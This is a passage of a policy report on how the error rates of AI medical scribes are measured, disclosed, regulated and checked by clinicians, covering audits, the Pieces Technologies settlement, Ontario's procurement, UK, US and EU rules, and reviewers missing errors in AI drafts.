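Fox and colleagues also tested how much their error rate depended on the review standard, the rule for deciding whether something counts as an error. They used 115 of their 565 notes and the 1,295 possible errors their software had listed in them. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these possible errors under the audit's strict instruction to reject whatever it defensibly could. The researchers had it judge them again under a lenient instruction to accept any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

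| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third settling disagreements | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction added 902 errors and removed none. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The share of the same notes flagged as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on who reviewed them and how.

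Neither end of that range is the true rate. Many of the extra errors are ones a careful clinician would correct but that would hardly give a patient grounds to sue. The clearest example is text under the wrong heading. The strict panel accepted 4.3% of those complaints, and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. But a strict reviewer will also reject some errors that matter, as the clinicians' checks on the audit suggested. The experiment tested only how reviewers judge a given list of possible errors, and a different search might have produced a different list.

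The standard can also affect comparisons between products. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors accepted was about four and a half times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the gap was only 1.2 times, and two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking. A clinic that compares one vendor's strict figure with another's lenient figure will learn almost nothing about which scribe is better.

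Fox and colleagues report that two vendors have each published a pair of error rates for the same notes. In Vachhani and colleagues' study, a reviewer flagged 35.2% of notes when any inference counted as unsupported, and 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences were allowed. In Bergman and colleagues' study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The higher rate is almost four times the lower one in both studies, but probably for different reasons. Vachhani and colleagues changed the definition of an error. In Bergman and colleagues' study, the clinicians may have missed real errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms.

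A vendor that publishes only one figure can choose the standard that makes its product look best, and readers may not be able to tell. One company advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but Fox and colleagues point out that the company counted an omission as a defect only if it was major or critical.

### How many notes did anyone check?

Suppose a vendor tests 100 notes and finds no serious errors. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a scribe that makes a serious error in 2% of notes will produce 100 clean ones in a row about 13% of the time. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, which is the highest error rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent notes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

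upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean notes, a vendor can claim a serious error rate below 3%, and with 300, a rate below 1%. To claim fewer than one serious error per 1,000 notes, the vendor needs about 3,000 clean notes, or about 4,700 notes in total if reviewers find one serious error among them.

This arithmetic assumes that the notes are independent and that reviewers catch every error. 3,000 notes made by running 30 scripts through a scribe 100 times each provide far less evidence than notes from 3,000 different visits. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the vendor needs 6,000 clean notes to support the same claim.

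Comparing two products also takes a large sample of notes. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed 115 notes, and the 95% interval for the share with an error ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. That is too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates are ten percentage points apart. A clinic would need about 330 independent notes from each product to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 25% error rate from a 35% one.

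### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* quotes two figures the company advertised, a "critical hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", which are numerically equal.

By the rule above, a rate below one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe error. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking enough of them would be difficult. If a reviewer spent five minutes comparing each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Software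 could check them faster, but the claim would then depend on how well the software finds severe errors.

The advertised phrase also lacks a unit. If it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it means one per 100,000 sentences, and each summary has 30 sentences, there could be up to 1,620. The per-sentence rate would also be much easier to support, because 10,000 summaries without a severe error contain 300,000 sentences.

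An error rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition from the case, which covers AI output that is "incorrect or misleading". A summary that left out a penicillin allergy might be misleading without containing an incorrect sentence, so a reviewer could easily fail to count it.

The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces on September 18, 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The attorney general said in a press release that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces paid no money but accepted stricter requirements for its future marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing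 Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. It agreed to give accurate information about its products' accuracy and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them.

Pieces objected that the press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* in Becker's Hospital Review. No court decided whether the advertised rate was false, so the settlement isn't evidence of the product's real error rate. Physicians at Davis thought that 5.3% of the notes they judged had an error that could do serious harm, which is about 5,000 times the advertised rate. They were judging a different product and used a different definition of severity, and a buyer would want to know how much of the gap came from the definition.

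### What a disclosure should contain

A reader needs at least eight pieces of information to interpret an error rate. The table lists them, using the audit by Fox and colleagues as an example, which discloses more than most audits do.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.47% of sentences can mean 36% of notes | 31.3% of notes had at least one error |
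| Type and severity of error | A clumsy sentence and an invented allergy would otherwise count the same | 476 of 617 graded findings could plausibly affect treatment or safety |
| Review standard | It can move the rate from 28% to 97% of notes | Strict, with the full instructions published |
| Sample and setting | Few notes, or easy ones, prove little | 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations |
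| Product version and date | Vendors update their products | June and August 2026, with no version numbers available |
| Results by speaker group | An average can hide a group with far more errors | English only, with results by source of consultation |
| Rate before and after human review | The draft and the filed record may differ | Before review only |
| Who did the testing | Testers may benefit from a high or low rate | A company that sells evaluation tools |

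A published error rate should specify which types of error the testers looked for. Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for wrong terminology for drugs and codes, or for biased language, and they warn that an error nobody searched for is unmeasured rather than absent. The review standard should also specify where in the note a fact has to appear. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 omissions that their panel had rejected and found that 10 had been rejected because the fact was elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication list would count some of those facts as missing.

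The setting can affect the error rate as much as the product does. The audit's overall rate of 31.3% depends on the mix of consultations the researchers chose, so a clinic with a different mix should expect a different rate.

Version numbers are harder to get than they should be. None of the three products came with a version identifier, so Fox and colleagues could publish only the date they made each note. Someone repeating the test, or a lawyer asking whether it covers the scribe that wrote a particular note, can't be sure the software is the same.

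Results by speaker group need a large enough sample in each group. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 10% of notes for most patients, but in 40% of notes for the one in ten whose accent it handles badly. The overall rate of 13% hides the problem. A test of 300 notes would include about 30 from the smaller group, and even if none of them had errors, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be about 10%.

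A clinic needs the error rate before human review to know how much its staff will have to catch. A court needs the rate after review, because it will see the signed record. Publishing both shows how much difference the reviewers make. A Medicare pilot shows why both figures are useful, although it uses AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance, not to take notes. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The clinicians had reversed more than half of the AI's refusals, which the final figure alone would not have shown.

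Readers who know who ran the test can allow for bias, but they need the published evidence to check for it. Vendors make an error rate harder to check when their terms of use forbid reproducing a product's notes at length. Because of such terms, Fox and colleagues could quote the transcripts freely but had to paraphrase longer passages from the notes.

### What American rules require

The closest thing to a federal disclosure rule for such software is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 facts about it. People often call this list a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the list includes the tool's developer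 and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, how the developer validated the tool, and how well it performs.

ONC published its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. It removes the model card and the duty to manage the tool's risks on December 28. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor a model whose performance drifts. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, so they don't show what the model cards cost.

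The old rule may never have covered most AI scribes. It applied to technology that supports decisions and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", according to the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A scribe that suggests a diagnosis or a billing code fits that definition reasonably well, but one that only writes up what people said fits it badly. A scribe sold separately from the certified record system could fall outside the rule altogether. The main loss from the repeal is therefore a useful model for disclosure, rather than protection that patients had from bad notes.

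ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the rule discouraged investment, and that other companies working in health care did not have to comply. When it proposed the repeal, it said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at one of the required facts. The California Department of Justice (2026) replied that hospitals need the information to choose and oversee tools. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals had told the department that they relied on vendors' assessments and couldn't see how the tools worked. The department suggested improving cards that people found hard to use instead of abolishing them.

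California has the stronger argument on error rates. A busy doctor has little use for a confidence interval, but a purchasing team or a lawyer may need one years later. Still, the 31 facts may not have been the right ones, and a list can burden small developers while leaving out the review standard. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the old requirements into their contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's terms.

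Consumer law, which Texas used against Pieces, can punish a vendor for a misleading figure, but a vendor that publishes no figure leaves regulators with none to challenge. A columnist for The American Bazaar complained in June 2026 that scribe companies promote their satisfaction scores and adoption rates without clearly disclosing their error rates.

According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing its own notes. But they found no official standard for calculating the rate, so two suppliers could both comply and still give figures that can't be compared.

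### Arguments against disclosure

Once an error rate affects sales, vendors have a reason to improve the rate without improving the notes. A vendor could test its scribe on quiet recordings, or train it on consultations that resemble the test. It could also make the scribe write less, which would reduce fabrications but increase omissions. Publishing both kinds of error would expose the last of these, and having an outside tester use recordings the vendor hasn't seen would make the other two harder. Some gaming would remain, but vendors can already choose which figures to advertise, and that is easier when they don't have to explain how they got them.

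A published rate can also look more exact than it is. The re-review experiment undermines the apparent precision of "31.3%", and readers tend to remember the number and forget the conditions. A vendor could give an interval and report the rate under both a strict and a lenient standard. A range like "between 28% and 97%" may be too vague on its own to help anyone choose a product, but if two products go through the same tests, a buyer can see whether one does better under both standards. It would be simpler still if a regulator or professional body set one standard, as the medical transcriptionists' association did for its members.

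Expense is a weaker objection now. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to search and review 565 notes, or roughly a dollar each. That excludes the clinicians' time and the time needed to play the recordings to the scribes, which has to be done in real time.

A more serious worry is that error rates could be misused in court. A lawyer might wrongly argue that because a third of a scribe's notes contain errors, there is a one-in-three chance that a disputed allergy is wrong. The rate covers every kind of error anywhere in the note. In the three-product audit, allergy and medication errors were the largest group, with about 47 distinct errors among 565 notes, so at most about 8% of the notes had one under the strict standard. A clinic could make the opposite mistake by telling the jury that 98.5% of the scribe's sentences are free of fabrications, when the disputed sentence is of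 a kind the scribe often gets wrong. Rates for each type of error would make both arguments easier to rebut.

Vendors may also fear that measuring errors creates evidence against them, and clinics may fear having to explain why they kept using a product with a known fault. These fears could discourage honest testing. A rule requiring every vendor to test would reduce the disadvantage of being the only one with a bad error rate on file. Keeping the figures private would leave the errors in patients' records and put patients in the same position as the sub-postmasters who could not see Fujitsu's error log.

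## What testing is required before such tools are used?

A buyer who doubts a vendor's published error rate can test the product before using it. Ontario tested AI scribes in 2024 and approved 20 products, all of which had made mistakes in the test. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how they were approved despite those mistakes.

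### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, wanted a list of vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy an AI scribe. Clinics don't have to use the list. In the first stage of selection, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements. In the second, the agency scored them out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

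To measure accuracy, the agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations. The vendors ran them through their own scribes offline, sent in the notes, and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. Health professionals then assessed the notes. Among the 20 approved products:

- Nine fabricated content, such as a therapy referral or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators also found an invented statement that there were "no masses found".
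- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate, since even a scribe that got both notes right could make errors in up to 78% of its notes (the 95% upper confidence bound). They did reveal a problem, though, because most of the products got a drug wrong in at least one of the two notes. The result hardly affected who was approved, which was a bigger failing than the small sample.

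| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

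No criterion at this stage had a minimum score. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed with no points for accuracy. A company with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

Letting vendors produce the notes offline made it easier to cheat on the test. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 40% of its notes. With one attempt at each of the two recordings, it has a 36% chance of producing two clean notes. If the vendor runs each recording three times and submits the best note, the chance rises to about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent and the vendor can spot the errors. The vendor could truthfully say it hadn't edited either note. The auditor described repeated runs as a risk but did not report that any vendor had done this.

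### How the agency and doctors replied

The auditor recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, security and bias controls, and set minimum scores for them. She also recommended live demonstrations and evidence of bias testing. Previously, vendors only had to describe how they dealt with bias, which can include misunderstanding patients with unfamiliar accents.

Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, saying that its existing criteria were appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores but mentioned only security and privacy when explaining their purpose. It will require bias test results and will "consider" live demonstrations. If accuracy gets its own minimum score, the dispute over weights matters much less, because a vendor could no longer offset inaccurate notes with points for having a local office. But these promises cover future purchases, and the auditor did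 not recommend retesting the 20 products already on the list.

Some doctors and consultants thought the audit was unfair. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026) that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved a great deal since. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, made the same point in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). They are right that the results are weak evidence about today's products. But the approvals rest on the same tests, so their age is also a reason to repeat them. Fox and colleagues found in the summer of 2026 that newer scribes still make mistakes.

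Another common reply was that doctors review the notes. The president of the Canadian Medical Association, Bolu Ogunyemi, compared this to checking notes written by a medical student. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that he had caught his scribe recording that a patient didn't drink when the patient had two drinks a week. Review catches some errors, though Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes. Review works better when the reviewer knows what to look for. A doctor who supervises a student soon learns what the student gets wrong, and could learn the same about a scribe from test results.

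The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said the errors came up during testing, according to a CBC story reposted by Boolokam. The audit does not describe the agency rejecting the products or making the vendors fix them before approval, so his statement is not reassuring.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the audit's most important finding was how far the agency relied on what vendors said about themselves. They mention one approved vendor that journalists caught using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist.

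### What England requires

England has more detailed rules, but it leaves most of the testing to the buyer. Two clinical-safety standards apply to every digital product used in the NHS. Under DCB0129, the supplier must assess the product's safety and document the result. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice that adopts the product must prepare its own safety case, log possible hazards such as a wrong drug name, and plan how to monitor them. Both standards are mandatory, but they govern how an organisation manages risk and do not set a maximum error rate.

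Most of the more specific instructions are advice. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations to define measures of accuracy, confirm that the product works for people with different accents, and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. A pilot can last up to four months but does not exempt the supplier from the rules, so a hospital can't avoid the safety work by calling its rollout a pilot.

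NHS England also keeps a list of suppliers, the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which had 30 names in October 2026. According to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, applicants submit documents, evidence of benefit in the NHS and a video of the product's features. Officials make only "preliminary completion checks". The published conditions do not include a common accuracy test, so they require less accuracy testing than Ontario did, where clinicians read two notes from each product. NHS England tells buyers that they are responsible for all assurance.

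### Is a scribe a medical device?

Suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, to join the English list, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario cited this rule as an example of good practice. Two months later, the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance under which most scribes don't count as medical devices.

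Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the testing required depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which determines whether the software is a medical device. Software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review and correct is not one. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it files its own transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's approval. The same summarising tool is also a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

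An AI scribe does not become a medical device just by recording an aspirin allergy the patient never mentioned. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave as described, but it does not treat an unintended output as a new purpose in itself. This guidance is the regulator's current view, not binding law, which is set out in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools select what is important enough to include, which can influence a later diagnosis. It also worries that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. The first point is persuasive, since a note that leaves out chest pain can mislead the next doctor as badly as wrong advice. By contrast, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the clarity.

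Class I registration would not have guaranteed accurate notes, though, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. The greater loss may be monitoring after a sale. Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which could reveal a pattern that no single clinic would see. Such patterns may already exist. A month after the MHRA's decision, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes making these errors.

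The British position isn't entirely settled. An NHS notice published the same day as the MHRA's guidance still listed Class I accreditation as a requirement for suppliers, while NHS England's guidance now requires registration only where it applies. The law may change again, because in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

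### The United States and the European Union

American law leads to a similar result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software for administrative support and certain electronic patient records. The exclusion for patient records does not cover software intended to analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. How the exclusions apply to AI scribes is partly a matter of interpretation, because Congress was not writing about them. A tool that only drafts a visit note for a clinician to review probably falls outside the FDA's authority, but one that recommends a treatment might fall within it.

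The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An accuracy statement would be very useful for AI-drafted records, but the Act doesn't clearly require one for most of the tools that draft them.

In health care, the Act relies largely on medical-device law. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by an outside body. A scribe that isn't a device would usually not be high-risk under this rule. For policing, the Act lists high-risk uses such as lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence and predicting who will offend, but not writing reports. Software that drafts a report from body-camera audio therefore seems not to be covered, although software that also pointed out contradictions in a witness's story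 might be.

Asylum summaries are more likely to be covered, because the list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. A tool like the Home Office's would fit that description fairly well if an EU country used it. Its provider could argue that summarising an interview is only preparatory work, which the Act exempts if it poses no significant risk. But that argument would be hard to make when officials use the summary to decide whether someone can stay.

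None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline to December 2, 2027 for systems on the list and to August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly gave more time. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026, but a clinic can follow them without checking its AI scribe's notes for accuracy.

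### What councils measured

British councils that bought transcription tools for social workers mostly tested for things other than accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute called their approach to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Eichler reported that the councils' assessments put efficiency ahead of the effects on people in care. This is understandable, because staff shortages and tight budgets were driving adoption, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

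Time saved is worth measuring, but it can be misleading on its own. Suppose a social worker used to spend 60 minutes writing up a visit and now spends 20 minutes checking and correcting an AI draft, saving 40 minutes. A colleague who files the draft after a two-minute glance saves 58 minutes. A council that measured only time would rate the colleague's use of the tool as better, even if the colleague had filed a false statement that a child's parents were fighting.

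The institute recommended that the government require transparency reports, broaden pilots and set up a centre to collect evidence on which AI tools work in public services. The UK's local government ministry may provide some of that evidence. It is developing a transcription tool for councils, starting with housing officers, and plans continuous automated tests of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). Automated tests can miss omissions, so people should check some of the results.

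### What a sound acceptance test adds

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer uses it. A good one would begin with recordings made where the tool will be used, with the same microphones and kinds of conversation. Scripted recordings can be too easy, as happened with the scenarios that Fox and colleagues wrote for their audit.

Scripts are still useful for testing particular situations that a tool might get wrong. A clinic's scripts could include a clinician who changes their mind about a splint, an inaudible answer about allergies, and a telephone call in which nobody can examine the patient. A council may need actors for its most sensitive cases, because recording a real child protection meeting to test software would be hard to justify.

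The recordings should include the people the software is most likely to misunderstand. NHS England mentions regional accents, people who speak English as a second language, and people with speech disorders. A council should add recordings of children and of meetings where several relatives talk at once, and report the results for each group separately.

The buyer should run the test, or watch it live, using the version that staff will get. It should decide in advance how many times to play each recording and keep every note the product writes, so that the vendor can't pick the best attempt. Repeated runs also show whether the product is consistent. If a scribe records the right dose twice and the wrong one the third time, the buyer knows that a single correct note is weak evidence of reliability.

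Severe errors need their own pass mark, set before anyone sees the results. If a single severe error means failure, almost any product will fail a long enough test. A buyer might instead check 100 notes and allow one with a severe error. If the notes are independent, a scribe that makes severe errors in 5% of notes would fail that test about 96% of the time. A scribe with a 1% rate would pass only about 74% of the time, so the buyer would sometimes reject a fairly good product. Ontario's scoring was too lenient, since a product could record the wrong drug and make up the points elsewhere.

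The buyer should repeat the test after each update, because the vendor can replace the language model behind the product. It should play the same recordings again and compare the new notes with the old ones. It should also add some new recordings each time, and keep them all private so that the vendor can't tune the product to them.

The buyer also has to know when the tool has been updated. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no version numbers, so a clinic may need a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, advises boards to secure rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model changes. If the vendor gives no notice, the buyer could run the test on a fixed schedule, such as monthly.

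### Who can afford it?

A large hospital can do all this fairly easily, but a practice with two doctors probably can't. Checking 100 notes at ten minutes each would take a clinician about 17 hours, and the practice would have to repeat the check for every product and major update. Software can do some of the searching, but someone still has to make the recordings and check what the software finds. Many councils couldn't afford thorough evaluations even before anyone asked them to test for severe errors.

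Testing would cost much less if clinics shared the work. An agency such as Supply Ontario could test 20 products on 100 recordings each and publish the results for every clinic in the province. AI review of the 2,000 resulting notes would cost about $2,000, at the roughly one dollar per note that Fox and colleagues spent. Clinicians' time and the work of playing the recordings would add to that. NHS England could run the same kind of tests on the 30 suppliers on its list and publish the results.

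A shared test can't reproduce every clinic's noisy rooms or every council's mix of languages, so each buyer would still need its own small check. Twenty local recordings would be too few to estimate how often rare errors occur, but they could reveal a bad microphone or an accent that the software handles poorly. A small practice could reasonably rely on the shared results for everything else.

Strict testing can also do harm if it delays a useful product. Glauser cites an American study in which the share of physicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Falk warns that if governments don't manage the technology formally, clinicians will go back to consumer tools that nobody oversees. Some already build their own tools. Ian Pun, a family doctor in Scarborough, Ontario, made a scribe that runs on his own computers, and also uses ChatGPT to write notes after removing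 identifying details. He says his scribe doesn't hallucinate if he tells it to use only the transcript. He could check this by running it on a shared set of test recordings, which would be as useful to doctors who build their own scribes as to those who buy from an approved list.

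## What does a human signature guarantee?

Doctors defended Ontario's approved AI scribes by pointing out that clinicians review the notes. Fox and colleagues call the clinician's signature "the reassurance offered" for AI scribes in general. The signature's value depends on what clinicians mean by it and how many errors they catch before signing.

### What the signer asserts

A clinician who signs the note about the thumb splint could be asserting any of these things:

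- I was there, and saw the patient leave in a wrist brace.
- I read the note, including the line about the splint.
- I compared the note with the recording or the transcript.
- I accept responsibility for the note, whoever drafted it.

A signature alone establishes only who is responsible for a note. That is mainly what a patient who wants to sue needs, but the next doctor needs someone to have read and checked the note.

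The rules usually require responsibility and some kind of review, but rarely mention the recording. Medicare's rules for American hospitals require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry in the record, which attaches a name to the note. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes or AI-generated notes. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, for example, wants clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete", but nobody can tell from a note alone that it is complete. A leaflet from the Royal Devon hospital trust makes patients a more modest promise, that clinicians will "always review the notes".

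Ontario's privacy commissioner comes closest to making the review visible. Someone has to review the AI's text for accuracy before it enters the patient's record. Until then, the software has to mark the text as unreviewed and block its disclosure, but a click can remove the mark. Atiku found that official sources agree strongly on the duty to check, but some don't say how to do it or how long it should take. He coded the documents alone. He also stopped searching in May 2026, so newer guidance may be more specific.

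Laws in Utah and California require police officers to certify that they have reviewed an AI-assisted report. Social workers have less guidance. According to CASCAIDr, an organisation that works on social care law, councils' transcription tools hold a document back until the social worker has signed it off. Some councils ban the tools from safeguarding work and formal assessments, while others allow them if the social worker reviews the result and the person concerned has consented. Professional Social Work Magazine reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute has asked regulators and councils for guidance with "clear accountability structures".

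### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Biro and colleagues tested directly whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts in a second 2025 study, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them, according to Epocrates. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

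These were simulated replies to messages, not notes of visits. A clinician who has just seen the patient may do better because they can compare the note with their own memory, but they may do worse at the end of a long clinic with 20 notes to sign.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a much smaller test of an error very like the one in the splint note. An AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and six physicians used the draft to write their own discharge notes. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced physician left it in. This is a good result, but the test covered only one error.

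Experience helps elsewhere too, though it doesn't solve the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Rating an image is a different task from checking a note, and the suggestions were wrong unusually often, but the same bias could easily affect a clinician checking a note who only half remembers what the patient said about allergies.

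Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. In a pilot with 100 admissions, residents changed a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of summaries written by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The senior physicians who read the summaries afterwards found more inaccuracies in the ones AI had drafted, so the residents' light editing did not mean the drafts were accurate.

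Records of everyday use show how much people edit AI-generated summaries, but not how well they check them. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (2026) analysed notes from a Swedish health care provider. Of the 376,596 notes in the original data, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits. Clinicians may have filed these notes unchanged, corrected them in the record system, or discarded them. For the notes they edited in the scribe, the median time between the first and last edit was 93 seconds, which excludes any reading before the first edit.

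Clinicians also vary in how much they correct AI-written notes, but they sign the notes in the same way. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the AI's documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

*For the record* credits human review with reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to come from the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, in which a professional transcriptionist corrected each note first, so they are weak evidence about a clinician reviewing notes alone.

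### Are omissions harder to catch than fabrications?

Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the planted-error experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This doesn't support what Biro and colleagues' audit of two scribes suggested, that omissions should be harder to catch because a clinician has to recall a missing fact but only has to recognise a false one. However, the experiment was a weak test of that argument, because the physicians were answering written messages and had no conversation to remember.

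Even with the source available, reviewers can miss important omissions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the conversations or hospital records behind them and mark anything important that was missing. Without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, taking an average of 11.4 minutes per review. They had the full source text and knew to look for omissions, so a busy clinician would probably find fewer. However, a language model decided what counted as an omission, and the clinicians may sometimes have disagreed with it for good reason.

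Individual readers also vary widely around the average. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. The weakest reader caught 42% and the best caught 92%, even though readers could detect these gaps from the report itself.

The evidence shows only that people miss a large share of both kinds of error. Nobody has properly tested whether omissions are harder to catch for a clinician who was at the visit.

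### When the draft changes the memory

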